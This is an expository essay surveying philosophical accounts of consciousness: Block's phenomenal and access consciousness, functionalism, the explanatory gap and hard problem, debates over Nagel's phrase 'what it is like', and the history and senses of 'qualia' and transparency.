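# Integrated information, qualia and "what it is like" as descriptions of consciousness

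## What is being asked, and what counts as a functional property

Consciousness, in the sense that philosophers find hardest to explain, means having experiences, such as tasting, seeing, hurting or feeling bored. Anyone who has experiences knows them first-hand, but researchers disagree about what kind of thing an experience is. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites a recent review that counted over 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, based on very different assumptions. Three descriptions of experience recur across this literature, and drinking a cup of coffee can illustrate all three.

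When someone sips coffee, there is something it is like for them to taste it, in the phrase that the philosopher Thomas Nagel made standard. There is presumably nothing it is like for the cup to hold the coffee. The drinker's experience also has qualities, such as bitterness, warmth and a roasted smell. Philosophers call these qualities "qualia", though the word also has several narrower senses. Together they make up the phenomenal character of the experience, which is what that particular experience is like for the person who has it. A sip of fresh coffee is among the opening examples in the entry on qualia in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

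The drinker also experiences the taste of the coffee, the sound of the music and the feel of the chair together, as parts of a whole. Bayne (2010), in *The Phenomenal Field*, describes hearing a rumba in a café while watching the bartender mix a mojito. There is something it is like to hear the rumba, something it is like to see the bartender, and something it is like to hear the rumba while seeing the bartender. Happening at the same time is not enough to unify experiences in this way. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Disunity of Consciousness in Everyday Experience*, imagines two people drinking the same beer at the same concert. One person's taste of the beer is not joined with the other person's hearing of the music.

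The question is what property, if any, these descriptions pick out. One influential proposal is that it is a functional property: to have an experience is to be in a state that plays a certain role in connecting the senses, the rest of the mind and behaviour. Judging this proposal requires care because people use both "consciousness" and "function" to mean several things.

### Phenomenal and access consciousness

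Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, distinguishes two meanings of "consciousness" that scientists and philosophers often conflate. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself. Block concedes that he cannot define it without circularity, so he points to it with near-synonyms such as "what it is like" and examples such as seeing, hearing, smelling, tasting and being in pain. He would also include thoughts, desires and emotions.

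A mental state is access-conscious when its content (what it represents) is poised for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Stoljar (*In Praise of Poise*) reads "poised" as a kind of disposition, so the content need not be currently in use. Block considers the speech condition inessential because he wants chimpanzees and other animals without language to qualify.

People with blindsight, who have damage to the primary visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can guess reliably about some features of what is there. Block takes them to lack both phenomenal and access consciousness of it. He then imagines "superblindsight", in which a patient has access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. The patient learns to prompt the guesses at will and just knows that there is a horizontal line in the blind area, the way some people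 just know the time. The patient can then reason and talk about the line without any visual experience of it. Block knows of no actual case.

As an example of experience without access, he describes someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. On his account, the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. The example will persuade only those who already accept that the unnoticed noise was an experience.

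Access consciousness is functional by definition, since a content is access-conscious because of what its representation does in the system. Block believes that phenomenal consciousness is not functional, and he identifies this as the controversial part of his view. One can accept his distinction and reject that belief, because two concepts may apply to one thing. Block (1996), in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, compares the two concepts to "water" and "H2O". Blindsight patients lack consciousness of a stimulus and cannot put information about it to rational use. Given this distinction, their case does not show that the function of experience is to make information usable, because the failure could equally lie in the machinery of access, and experience might play some other part or none.

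### Roles and realisers

A functional property is one that consists in playing a causal role: in having certain causes and certain effects. Block (1996), in *What is Functionalism?*, begins with the carburettor. Anything that mixes fuel and air in an internal combustion engine is a carburettor, whatever its material. He then describes a machine simple enough to define completely. It keeps track of whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s, and it has two states, S1 and S2. If it is in S1 and receives a 1, it emits "Odd" and goes into S2. If it is in S2 and receives a 1, it emits "Even" and goes back to S1. Nothing more belongs to the nature of S1, so one can define it without mentioning gears or circuits:

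x is in S1 ⇔ ∃P ∃Q [ x has P; and (P, 1) → ("Odd", Q); and (Q, 1) → ("Even", P) ]

Under this definition, x is in S1 if x has some property P, there is some property Q, and the two are related to each other, to the input and to the outputs in the way just described. The definition doesn't specify what P and Q are. P might be the position of a gear in one machine and a voltage in another. The physical state that plays the role in a given machine is called the realiser of S1. Different states can play the same role, which is called multiple realisation.

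A system realises the definition only if a different input would also have led to the result the definition prescribes. Suppose someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice, then pairs the bucket's successive physical states with S1 and S2, and the heat it gives off with "Odd" and "Even". The pairing fits what happened, but the bucket does not meet this condition, so it is not a counting machine.

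Functionalism extends this treatment to the mind. Levin's *Functionalism* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a deliberately simple theory of pain. On this theory, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire prevents it, wincing or moaning. The firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, might play this role in humans, and a silicon-based state might play it in a Martian. *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that many philosophers conclude from such cases that pain cannot be identical with any one type of physical state.

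Functionalists disagree about which property pain is. Role functionalists say it is the higher-level property of being in some state that plays pain's causal role. Realiser functionalists say human pain is C-fibre firing, and use the role only to identify which state is pain. Strictly speaking, only role functionalism makes pain a functional property.

Functional properties are better contrasted with intrinsic properties than with physical ones. A thing has its intrinsic properties purely because of how it is in itself. An object's mass is intrinsic, whereas its weight depends on the gravity around it. Critics of functionalism suspect that the taste of coffee is intrinsic too. A functionalist can believe that everything is made of physical particles, and deny only that pains count as pains because of some physical feature they share. Functionalism doesn't require this belief, though. Block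 points out that an immaterial soul could operate the counting machine, provided it followed the rules.

### Four ways to have the same function

Two systems can have "the same function" in at least four senses. The least demanding is that they give the same outputs for the same inputs. Tye's *Qualia*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two computers that multiply any two numbers, M and N. They are functionally identical in this sense, but they may run quite different programs. One might add M to itself repeatedly, while the other multiplies digit by digit and carries.

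Performing the same computation is a stricter condition, since it requires the two systems to go through corresponding steps. The same program can still run on very different hardware. Computational functionalists hold that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out.

Two systems have the same inner causal organisation when their parts affect one another in the same ways. This comparison always needs a stated level of detail. Block's counting machine could be a single switch with two positions, or it could be two people, each in charge of one of the two rules. The switch and the pair of people have the same organisation at the level of the rules but not at the level of parts, because the switch is a single component and the people are two components that must take turns. A duplicate that copied a human brain neuron by neuron would share much more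 with the original than a computer that only reached the same results by the same steps.

Biological purpose is a separate matter because it depends on history. A heart that has stopped still has the purpose of pumping blood. Tye discusses Swampman, an imaginary molecule-for-molecule replica of a person that forms by accident when lightning strikes a log in a swamp. Swampman would match the person in outputs, computation and causal organisation, but on the historical view his parts have no purpose, because evolution did not shape them to do anything. Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, sets purpose aside and uses "function" for any causal role in producing behaviour. The word also has this meaning in most of the debate about functionalism.

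The choice of level changes what a functionalist is committed to. A very coarse level risks attributing pain to anything that produces the right behaviour, while a very fine one means that people share too few mental states. Block gives the example of two people who stub their toes, one of whom says "damn" and the other "darn". If every such difference counts, their pains are functionally different, and so are the related desires and beliefs, which leaves the two people sharing almost no mental states. The choice also matters for opponents of functionalism, because showing that experience is more than a pattern of inputs and outputs does not yet show that it is more than a pattern of causes inside the head.

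### The explanatory gap and the hard problem

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, compares two identity statements, that heat is the motion of molecules and that pain is the firing of C-fibres. Physics and chemistry make it intelligible how moving molecules could do everything people associate with heat, such as expanding the mercury in a thermometer, which leaves nothing about heat to explain. C-fibre firing may likewise explain how pain warns of damage and prompts withdrawal, but not why pain feels the way it does. Levine calls this the explanatory gap, and he finds the same gap in statements that identify pain with a functional state. His claim is about what people can understand and know, and he does not conclude that materialism is false. Without an explanation of the feeling, however, nobody can tell how closely a creature must resemble a human, physically or functionally, to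 feel human pain.

Chalmers gave the difficulty its best-known name, the "hard problem" of why discriminating stimuli, integrating information, reporting one's own states or controlling behaviour comes with experience at all. He calls the problems of explaining how a system performs these functions "easy" because solving them means finding a mechanism, although he expects that to take a century or two of work. Someone who agrees that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, and then asks why it is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene". Chalmers sees no such misunderstanding in someone who accepts a full account of how the brain discriminates and reports colours and then asks why there is an experience of red. He allows that experience may turn out to have a function, but denies that anyone can say in advance that explaining some function will explain experience.

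### The possible answers

Philosophers have given, or could give, six broad answers to the question of what the three descriptions refer to. A person may also combine them, using one answer for why there is experience at all and another for why coffee tastes the way it does.

- The words name a function that researchers can already describe. Access consciousness is one candidate. Another is the global workspace of the psychologist Bernard Baars, a kind of shared blackboard through which specialised processes in the brain make information available to one another.
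- They name a function that nobody has yet identified. Psychofunctionalists expect scientific psychology to discover the roles that define mental states, so the role that matters for experience need not be one that common sense would recognise.
- They name a physical or biological property that is not functional, such as a particular kind of brain activity. Levine reports a mixed version, on which the right functional organisation makes a creature conscious and the physical realiser settles what its experiences are like.
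- They name something non-physical, a view for which Tye cites Chalmers and Frank Jackson. Russellian monists, who take their name from Bertrand Russell, come close to it: they hold that matter has an intrinsic nature which physics does not describe, and that this nature is crucial to experience. Tye regards the question of whether to call their view physicalist as a verbal one.
- They name nothing. Illusionists such as Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish hold that people seem to themselves to have experiences with phenomenal character, and that introspection misleads them.
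- They name no single thing. Block calls consciousness a "mongrel concept" and offers a precedent from the seventeenth century, when experimenters in Florence used one term, roughly "degree of heat", for both heat and temperature. When they tested whether a source could melt paraffin, source A came out hotter than source B. When they measured how much ice each could melt in a given time, B came out hotter than A. The contradiction disappears once there are two words.

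## The phrase "what it is like"

Philosophers usually define phenomenal consciousness with the phrase "what it is like", which most of them take from Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Nagel wrote that a creature is conscious exactly when "there is something that it is like to be that organism", meaning something it is like for the organism itself. He called this the "subjective character of experience". He explained in a footnote that the phrase refers to how an experience is for the subject, not what it resembles.

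### Nagel's argument

Nagel denied that any analysis in terms of functional states could capture subjective character, because one could ascribe the same states to robots that behaved like people but experienced nothing. He allowed that such robots might be impossible, since anything complex enough to behave like a person might have experiences, but he thought nobody could discover this just by analysing the concept of experience. He also accepted that experiences cause behaviour and that one can describe them functionally, and denied only that such a description is complete. He did not say how closely the robots' inner organisation would match that of a human brain, so it is unclear which level of functional detail he was arguing against.

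His discussion of bats explains why he thought the omission was serious. He assumes that bats have experiences, since they are mammals, and therefore that there is something it is like to be one. Most bats perceive the world by echolocation. They emit high-pitched shrieks and use the echoes to judge the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of objects. No human sense works this way, so there is no reason to suppose that echolocation feels like anything a human can experience or imagine.

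People can imagine things only with materials from their own experience. Someone might picture having webbed arms, catching insects in their mouth at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic all day. This would tell them what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat, but Nagel wanted to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Imagining human experience with parts added or removed does not answer that question. People can form a rough idea, because bats presumably feel some versions of pain, fear and hunger, but Nagel believed that these experiences also have a specific character that humans cannot conceive. In response to doubts that such facts could exist, he described intelligent Martians who cannot conceive of human experience. They would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing precise it is like to be human, and humans know this.

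Nagel held that one can grasp what an experience is like only by taking up, at least roughly, the point of view of a creature that has it. Many individuals can share a type of point of view, so one person can know what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough. He was therefore not claiming that experiences are private. Physical facts can be understood from many points of view. A Martian who could not see could still understand lightning, because there is more to lightning than how it looks. Scientists generally get closer to the real nature of a thing by relying less on how it appears to human senses. Nagel thought that this strategy would lead them away from experience, because how things are for the subject is what they need to explain.

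Nagel thought physicalism might be true, but that people in 1974 had no idea how it could be, much as a pre-Socratic philosopher would have had no idea how matter could be energy. He proposed an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences, at least in part, in terms that creatures without those experiences could understand. He expected this to work better for the structure of perception than for loose comparisons such as "Red is like the sound of a trumpet".

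Other philosophers used the phrase before Nagel. Farrell (2016), in *‘What it is Like’ Talk is not Technical Talk*, cites Bertrand Russell, who wrote in the Encyclopaedia Britannica in 1926 that people know what it is like to see a star, but not the nature of the events that make up the ray of light. Ludwig Wittgenstein used the phrase in the 1940s. Another Farrell, B. A. Farrell, wrote in 1950 that anyone looking at a red patch knows what it is like to have the corresponding experience. T. L. S. Sprigge came close to Nagel's definition in 1971, when he wrote that to wonder about an object's consciousness is to wonder what it must be like to be that object.

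### Four ordinary senses

People also ask what films, cities and jobs are like. *What-it's-like talk is technical talk* (Owesen, 2023) distinguishes four ordinary senses of the phrase. Suppose someone says, "Maya knows what it is like to taste this fruit."

- In the evaluative sense, Maya knows that tasting it is delicious, or disgusting.
- In the descriptive sense, she knows some other fact about the tasting, such as which brain activity it consists in.
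- In the resemblance sense, she knows that tasting it is similar to tasting some other fruit.
- In the ability sense, she can imagine, remember and recognise the taste. This is a sense of the whole expression "know what it is like".

Maya could learn from a book that the fruit is delicious, that it tastes similar to another fruit she likes, and what happens in the brain of someone eating it. One might still say that she will not know what it is like until she tries it. Owesen uses a case like this to show that the ability sense is distinct from the others.

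The evaluative sense is too narrow to be the one in Nagel's definition. A walk down the street may prompt no evaluation, and a person asked what it was like may reply, "Nothing in particular," but philosophers who believe in phenomenal consciousness still count the walk as an experience. The descriptive and resemblance senses are too broad, because one can describe anything and everything resembles something. To define consciousness with either of them, a philosopher would have to restrict it to descriptions or resemblances that concern how an experience feels, and that restriction would supply most of the definition's content.

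### Hacker's and Snowdon's objections

Hacker (2002) argues in *Is There Anything it is Like to be a Bat?* that the phrase is bad English. If someone says that watching a match was exciting, then there was something that it was for them to watch it, namely exciting. Hacker denies that there was something it was *like* for them to watch it, because the answer is "exciting", not "like exciting". In his view, Nagel's wording mixes two legitimate forms of speech, the judgement that one thing is like another and the question of what attitude someone took to an experience.

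Hacker adds that most experiences involve no such attitude. Someone who walks past a lamp post and then a postbox has two different experiences, but neither need feel any particular way. Smelling roses and smelling lilac may be equally delightful, and the difference is in what the person smells. He concludes that experiences differ in their objects, and that none has a further "feel" unique to it.

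He separately objects to asking what it is like for a bat to be a bat. The question "What is it like for a woman to be a soldier?" makes sense because men can be soldiers too, and because a woman can be something other than a soldier. But only a bat can be a bat, and a bat cannot be anything else. So the question about the bat can only mean "What is a bat's life like?", and a well-informed person could answer that without resembling a bat.

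Paul Snowdon (2010) objects that what philosophers say with the phrase is either trivial or false. The phrase's ordinary senses suggest how this could happen. If the definition means that a conscious state is some way or other, it is trivial, because a stone is also some way or other. If it means that every conscious state prompts an evaluation, it is false, because the uneventful walk prompts none.

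### Rival analyses of the wording

Hellie (2007), in *‘There’s something it’s like’ and the Structure of Consciousness*, gives an account of the grammar that weakens Hacker's complaint about "like". A good answer to "What is Cheney like?" is "secretive", and nobody expects to hear "like secretive". The word "like" therefore drops out of answers about politicians just as it drops out of answers about experiences. Hellie's explanation is that "like this" stands in for a predicate in the way that "him" stands in for a name. "Cheney shot someone" leaves open which person Cheney shot. Similarly, "Cheney is like something" leaves open which predicate is true of him. If e is an experience, "e is like something" has this form:

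∃X (Xe)

In words, there is some way, X, that e is. This is true of anything that exists, so any reference to consciousness has to come from elsewhere. Hellie suggests that it may come from the words "for the subject". He shows that these words add meaning of their own with the sentence "There's something it's like for Bill for John to eat a cucumber", in which John eats and Bill has to listen. Hellie considers several meanings for this "for" without choosing between them. The experience might be some way as regards its subject, in the subject's possession, or in the subject's awareness. Or the word might simply mark who undergoes the experience, much as the grammar of "Brutus stabbed Caesar" marks who acted and who was acted on.

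The choice matters because someone could build a theory of consciousness into the grammar of the phrase. Eric Lormand (2004) argues that "for" means "in the presence or sight of" and that "like" means "perceptually appears". If so, it would be true by definition that people perceive their own conscious experiences. Hellie replies that the Oxford English Dictionary supports this use of "for" with only two quotations, one from *Beowulf* and one from a religious text of 1175.

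Stoljar (2016), in *The Semantics of ‘What it’s like’ and the Nature of Consciousness*, proposes that these sentences describe "affective relations" between events and individuals. D’Ambrosio and Stoljar, in *Two Notions of Resemblance and the Semantics of ’What it’s Like’*, state the proposal for a toothache. There is something it is like to x for y to have a toothache if and only if:

∃W (y's having a toothache affects x in way W)

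Normally x and y are the same person, but they can differ. If Mary becomes anxious whenever Bill goes bungee jumping, there is something it is like for Mary for Bill to jump. The analysis also allows for Snowdon's observation that people ask what it will be like for the United Kingdom to leave the European Union. Leaving would affect the country in some way, whether or not a country can have experiences.

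An obvious objection to Stoljar's analysis is that people can see red without feeling anything about it. *Verbal Disputes in the Theory of Consciousness* (Gottlieb, 2018) describes two replies Stoljar has. First, "feel" in ordinary English covers more than bodily sensations and emotions, as when someone feels that a class has taken forever. Second, Stoljar can extend the analysis so that the red thing need only seem some way to the person who sees it. Either reply saves the analysis by stretching "feels" or "seems" to cover every experience. A critic might say that anyone who understands the words in this stretched sense already has the notion of phenomenal consciousness.

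*A defence of the resemblance meaning of 'What it's like'* (Gaskin 2019) defends the reading that Nagel rejected, on which "like" means "resembles". The best-known objection, from the philosopher David Lewis, is that someone who has tasted neither Vegemite nor Marmite does not learn what it is like to taste Vegemite by learning that it tastes like Marmite. D'Ambrosio and Stoljar respond by distinguishing two ways of resembling something. John can resemble a particular pig, which requires that pig to exist, or he can resemble a pig without resembling any particular one, which requires only that he have some properties characteristic of pigs. He could have those properties even if there were no pigs.

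In this looser use, to resemble something is just to have certain properties. Someone who knew everything tasting Vegemite resembles would know all the properties of the experience, including how it tastes, so Lewis's objection would fail. The resemblance reading is then equivalent to the view that an experience is some way. If the reading concerns only resemblance in how an event affects someone, it is equivalent to Stoljar's own analysis. The three accounts are therefore much closer than their supporters assumed. Gaskin, who rejects the affective analysis, concludes that the meaning of the phrase has no special bearing on consciousness, and that this somewhat deflates the hard problem.

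### Technical term or ordinary English

Farrell rejects one reply to Hacker and Snowdon, which is that they are criticising everyday English, whereas philosophers use "what it is like" as a technical term, much as physicists use "work". People who introduce a technical term normally say which words are technical and explain what they mean. Nagel did this for "subjective character", but neither he nor the earlier philosophers did it for "what it is like".

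Farrell also found that people outside philosophy used the phrase to talk about experience before Russell did. In a 1912 translation of Anton Chekhov's *The Sea-gull*, Nina asks a writer what it is like to be famous, and then what sensations fame gives him. A 1938 newspaper described a blind man who regretted losing his sight too early to remember what it is like to see. This example also counts against Hacker, because the man surely did not regret forgetting whether he enjoyed seeing.

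Owesen defends the technical view and argues that the ordinary senses can account for examples of this kind. A text from 1891 remarks that a certain man does not know what it is like to be scorched by lightning. The writer might have meant that the man does not know how dreadful it is, or that it stops the heart. Owesen concedes that the text need not be read in these ways, and relies on an explanation of why philosophers disagree. If the phrase is technical, some philosophers could have missed this because its many ordinary uses misled them or because they are too immersed in philosophy to notice. Owesen sees no plausible reason why Lewis, Peter Carruthers and others would have thought the phrase technical if it were ordinary.

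But Farrell had already suggested one. The words seem to be about similarity, but philosophers don't use them to discuss that. The phrase also became common in philosophy only after Nagel's paper, and few people had studied it closely. A philosopher could easily infer from this that Nagel had coined a term. Owesen's argument therefore gives the technical view little advantage.

If the technical view were true, the usual definition of phenomenal consciousness would be uninformative, because only people who already know what "phenomenally conscious" means would know the technical meaning of "something it is like". They would learn only that a state is phenomenally conscious when it is phenomenally conscious. Non-philosophers' use of the phrase would also be no evidence that they believe in phenomenal consciousness, so philosophers could not dismiss those who deny its existence merely for defying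 common sense.

Stoljar maintains that, on his own analysis of the phrase, Nagel's definition is not empty. But treating the phrase as ordinary English is not enough to keep the definition from being empty, because if the phrase means only "is some way", the definition applies to everything. McGinn, in *On What It's Like*, would abandon the phrase. He considers it nearly vacuous and thinks it fits sensations but not conscious states in general. Philosophers who keep it can still use it as Block does, to point to experience rather than to define it.

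### What non-philosophers say

Experiments offer some evidence about whether people outside philosophy share the idea. Daniel Gregory and colleagues (2022), whose data Owesen discusses, asked people unfamiliar with philosophy about Mary, an imaginary colour-blind scientist who is an expert on colour vision. After an operation gives her colour sight, Mary sees a red tomato. Most participants tended to agree that she learns what it is like to see red.

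Their written comments show that agreeing with this sentence does not settle what they meant by it. One participant explained that nobody can imagine a colour they have never seen. Another wrote that Mary would now be able to identify red. Owesen thinks these participants understood the phrase in the ability sense. That is a reasonable reading, although Owesen found many other comments hard to interpret. A person might also mention Mary's new abilities because they assume she gained them by having a new kind of experience.

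Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery (2010) approached the issue without using the phrase. They described a simple robot that moved a red box when told to, or that let go of a box after an electric shock, and asked whether it had seen red or felt pain. Non-philosophers tended to say that the robot saw red but did not feel pain. This is surprising if non-philosophers have a concept of phenomenal consciousness, since philosophers treat seeing red and feeling pain as standard examples of it. But the participants may have taken "see red" to mean only that the robot could detect the colour, which it evidently could. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2020), whom Owesen cites, also argue that the concept is not widespread.

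### The same definition in two theories

Philosophers may not all mean the same thing by "what it is like". Higher-order theories of consciousness hold that a mental state is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of being in it. First-order theories deny this. Both sides accept Nagel's definition, but Gottlieb argues that they interpret it differently.

A dispute about visual extinction, a condition caused by damage to the brain's parietal lobe, shows the difference. People with the condition can report an object on either side of their visual field when it appears alone. When objects appear on both sides at once, they report only the one on the unimpaired side. Block, a first-order theorist, believes that they may still have a conscious experience of the other object. David Rosenthal, a higher-order theorist, replies that there is nothing it is like *for them* to see that object,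 because they are unaware of seeing it.

Gottlieb follows Stoljar in calling this the "emphatic argument", because it depends on stressing the word "for". The argument works if "There is something it is like for Michael to see the sunset" means that his seeing the sunset seems some way to Michael. If his seeing seems some way to him, he must be aware of it, and the higher-order principle follows. On Stoljar's analysis, the sentence means that Michael feels some way as a result of seeing the sunset, which could be true even if he were unaware of his seeing. Gottlieb concludes that each side is right in its own language, and that their disagreement over whether conscious states require such awareness is verbal.

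Farrell (2020), in *Commentary On Gottlieb’s ‘Verbal Disputes’*, objects that the reading Gottlieb ascribes to higher-order theorists differs from the one Stoljar described. Gottlieb (2020), in *Replies to Commentators*, grants that the phrase "what it is like" is a good way to point to consciousness "but not much more", but insists that many higher-order theorists do try to derive their theory from it. If the phrase only points to consciousness, higher-order theorists need another argument, because a first-order theorist can accept the definition and reject their reading of "for".

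### Whether the phrase excludes a functional property

A functionalist can accept the definition under any of these readings, because none of them specifies what kind of property the phrase picks out. The X in Hellie's formula could be a functional property. The meaning of "affects" allows an event to affect someone in way W by putting them into a state with a certain causal role. On the higher-order reading, a functionalist could try to explain how an experience seems to its subject in terms of one mental state representing another.

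Nagel's opposition to functional analysis has to rest on his arguments. His robot example concerns what one can learn by analysing a concept, and he allowed that such robots might be impossible. Nobody could have discovered that water is H2O by analysing the concept of water either. His argument about points of view threatens functionalism more seriously, because functional descriptions are objective in his sense. A Martian could learn everything about the causal role of human pain without being able to adopt a human point of view.

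Whether pain could still be that role depends on whether the point of view belongs to the experience itself or to our way of thinking about it. Nagel assigned the human point of view on lightning to our way of thinking about it, so the Martian misses nothing about lightning itself. For experience, he called the point of view "the essence of the internal world". A functionalist has to reply that the two cases are alike, and that humans and Martians can think of the same property in different ways. The grammar of "what it is like" is compatible with both positions.

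## Qualia and phenomenal character

The phrase "what it is like" leaves open whether experience is a functional property, but the word "qualia" does not always do so. Some philosophers use "qualia" for whatever an experience is like, while others define qualia as non-functional properties. The confusion is partly historical, because the word's technical use began with properties of sense data, which most philosophers no longer believe exist.

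### From Peirce to C. I. Lewis

Crane (2000), in *The origins of qualia*, traces "quale" (the singular) to Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, and dates his use of it to 1866. Peirce thought that every combination of sensations has its own quale, as does every day, every week and a person's whole consciousness. Champagne (2016), in *Can Pragmatists Believe in Qualia?*, describes an exercise in which Peirce asks the reader to consider a feeling of red and nothing else. Peirce conceded that nobody is ever really in such a state, but thought one could still consider the quality apart from everything it is related to.

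Brian Keeley finds that philosophers and psychologists regularly used the word "quale" from the 1870s to the early twentieth century, mainly when discussing pleasure and pain and how people experience space. William James, for instance, denied that any single quale of sensation could make someone aware of a position.

The technical use of "qualia" comes mainly from C. I. Lewis's *Mind and the World Order* (1929). Lewis divided experience into "the given", which stays the same whatever a person thinks or wants, and the interpretation the mind adds to it. The given consists of qualia, such as the immediate redness or loudness of what someone senses, and a person can recognise the same quale on different occasions.

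Lewis insisted that qualia are not properties of physical objects. An object's blueness can produce many different colour qualia in different situations, and it lasts longer than any momentary appearance. People can identify a quale only indirectly, by saying what something "looks like" or when the quale tends to occur. Lewis added that replacing one quale with another in a person's experience, with all its relations unchanged, would make no difference to anyone's practical interests. A functional definition therefore cannot capture qualia, because it mentions only relations.

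Lewis held that qualia belong to the event in which the given appears to someone, rather than to physical objects. Crane argues that this made his view very close to the sense-datum theory then popular in Britain. H. H. Price illustrated that theory in 1932 with the example of seeing a tomato. The viewer can doubt that it is a tomato rather than a piece of painted wax, or that any material thing is there at all, but cannot doubt that something red and round is present to them. Because the viewer could have the same experience with no material thing there, sense-datum theorists concluded that what is present is a non-physical object, a sense-datum. Crane thinks Lewis's given could be called a sense-datum, and his qualia its properties, without being misleading.

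Most philosophers later gave up sense-data, because they saw no place for non-physical objects in a scientific account of perception. Many kept qualia, but the word changed its meaning. On Crane's account, they reasoned that if the red a person is aware of is not a property of the tomato, and there is no sense-datum for it to belong to, it must be a property of the experience itself. Crane considers this much less obvious than its supporters assume. Someone who tastes retsina for the first time, for example, seems to learn something about the wine. Crane borrows a diagnosis from the philosopher M. G. F. Martin, that "how something looks to you" can mean either how it is with you when you look at the thing or how the thing appears to be.

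Crane's later *A Short History of Philosophical Theories of Consciousness in The 20th Century* suggests that Lewis's qualia were a first step in separating consciousness from intentionality, the mind's capacity to be about things. Representationalists have since tried to reunite the two.

### Four meanings of "qualia"

Tye's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which he revised in September 2025, distinguishes four current senses of the word.

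- **Broad sense:** the qualities that make up the phenomenal character of an experience, whatever their nature. Seeing a bright turquoise patch in a paint shop differs in this respect from seeing a dull brown one.
- **Sense-datum sense:** the properties of an inner, non-physical picture. Someone looking at a painting of a dalmatian can attend to the dog it depicts or to the blobs of paint. According to the sense-datum theory, someone who sees a real dalmatian can likewise attend to the intrinsic features of a mental picture, and these features alone settle what the experience is like.
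- **Narrow sense:** intrinsic features of experiences that people can introspect, that do not represent anything and that are solely responsible for phenomenal character. They could vary while everything the experience represents stayed the same. They may be physical. Tye thinks this has perhaps become the most common use.
- **Strictest sense:** intrinsic features that are also non-physical and impossible to put into words, and about which their owner cannot be mistaken.

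A customer in the paint shop who agrees that seeing the turquoise patch differs from seeing the brown one has accepted qualia in the broad sense, but she may still reject qualia in other senses of the term. If she believes that she sees the patch itself and not an inner picture of it, she rejects qualia as properties of sense-data. If she thinks that her two experiences differ only in the colours they represent, she also rejects qualia in the narrow sense. She rejects qualia in the strictest sense if she takes her experience to be a process in her brain, or admits that she could misjudge it.

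A philosopher who says there are no qualia is not necessarily denying that there is something it is like to see turquoise. She would be denying this only if she used "qualia" in the broad sense, to mean what an experience is like. Daniel Dennett's *Quining Qualia* (1988) begins with the familiar definition "the ways things seem to us", but the qualia he attacks are ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly apprehensible.

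The narrow sense of "qualia" complicates the question of whether qualia are functional. Ned Block stipulates that qualia are neither functional nor representational. On his definition, qualia are trivially not functional properties, and the dispute is over whether any exist. Functionalists can believe in qualia in the broad sense, and the question is then what qualia are.

### Which states have phenomenal character

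Philosophers who accept phenomenal character generally attribute it to perceptions, bodily sensations, emotions and moods. Tye analyses some other states as mixtures. For example, someone angry that burglars have broken into their house has a belief about the house and a feeling of anger, and only the feeling has phenomenal character. Similarly, a strong desire for a week in Venice may come with a feeling of being pulled.

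Whether conscious thought has phenomenal character is more controversial. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the belief that cherry lollipops are red. Most readers already believed this but were not thinking about it until they read the previous sentence. Some will also have pictured a lollipop. The mental image presumably has phenomenal character, but it is unclear whether the thought has any of its own.

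Galen Strawson counts understanding a sentence, or suddenly remembering something, as a kind of experience in its own right, comparable to seeing or hearing. Tye disagrees. People often hear an inner voice when they read or think, and they may also have images or feel tense or bored. He argues that no phenomenal character remains without these. Susanna Siegel and Tim Bayne have defended an intermediate view, on which hearing someone speak a familiar language represents the meanings of the words as well as their pitch and loudness, so the meanings contribute to what the hearing is like.

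Defenders of the view that thought has its own phenomenal character point out that a person can think, hope or dread that there are cherry lollipops in the jar. The content is the same each time, but people can normally tell at once which state they are in, and this would be puzzling if the states felt the same. The argument is not decisive. Hope and dread usually involve emotions, which Tye's account already includes, and a mental state might cause a person to know what kind of state it is without any feeling as evidence. But if thought does have its own phenomenal character, a theory of experience that deals only with the senses and the body is incomplete.

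### The transparency of experience

Philosophers who believed in narrow qualia often appealed to introspection, but in 1990 Gilbert Harman used introspection to argue against such qualia. He asked readers to look at a tree and try to attend to the intrinsic features of their visual experience. He predicted that they would find only features of the tree, including its relation to their viewpoint.

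In a simpler example from Tye, someone looks at a round red patch on a white wall, then turns their attention to their experience of it. The redness and roundness still seem to belong to the patch, and the person finds no additional quality that seems to belong to the experience. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience, because the person seems to look through the experience to the wall.

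The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) extends the point to hallucination. Suppose someone sees a ripe tomato and hallucinates another beside it that looks exactly the same red. If the first red is the colour of the real tomato, the second must be the colour of the hallucinated one, which exists only in the sense that the experience represents it.

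It takes only two premises to get from here to representationalism, the view that the phenomenal character of an experience is determined by, or identical to, what the experience represents. The first is that if an experience had any phenomenal features besides those involved in representing things, people could find them by introspection. The second is that even the most determined introspection never finds such features.

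Representationalism also offers a solution to an old puzzle about where colours are. After a red flashbulb goes off, Bertie sees a green after-image. Nothing in the room or in his brain is green, which seems to leave only something non-physical to be green. A representationalist replies that Bertie's experience represents a green blob that does not exist, much as people can believe in a god that does not exist. Crane regards this as the modern way of preserving the sense-datum theory's insight that experience seems to present something to the person who has it.

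Block rejects the argument from transparency. He believes that experiences have "mental paint", intrinsic features that enable them to represent what they do, and he claims that he can introspect these features. People know by introspection what it is like to see blue. If what it is like consists in an intrinsic feature of the experience, they are aware of that feature whether or not it strikes them as intrinsic. This reply is fair, because someone looking at a glass of water is aware of H2O even if nothing about the experience tells them so. Harman's exercise shows how experience strikes people who attend to it, but it doesn't settle the nature of what they are attending to.

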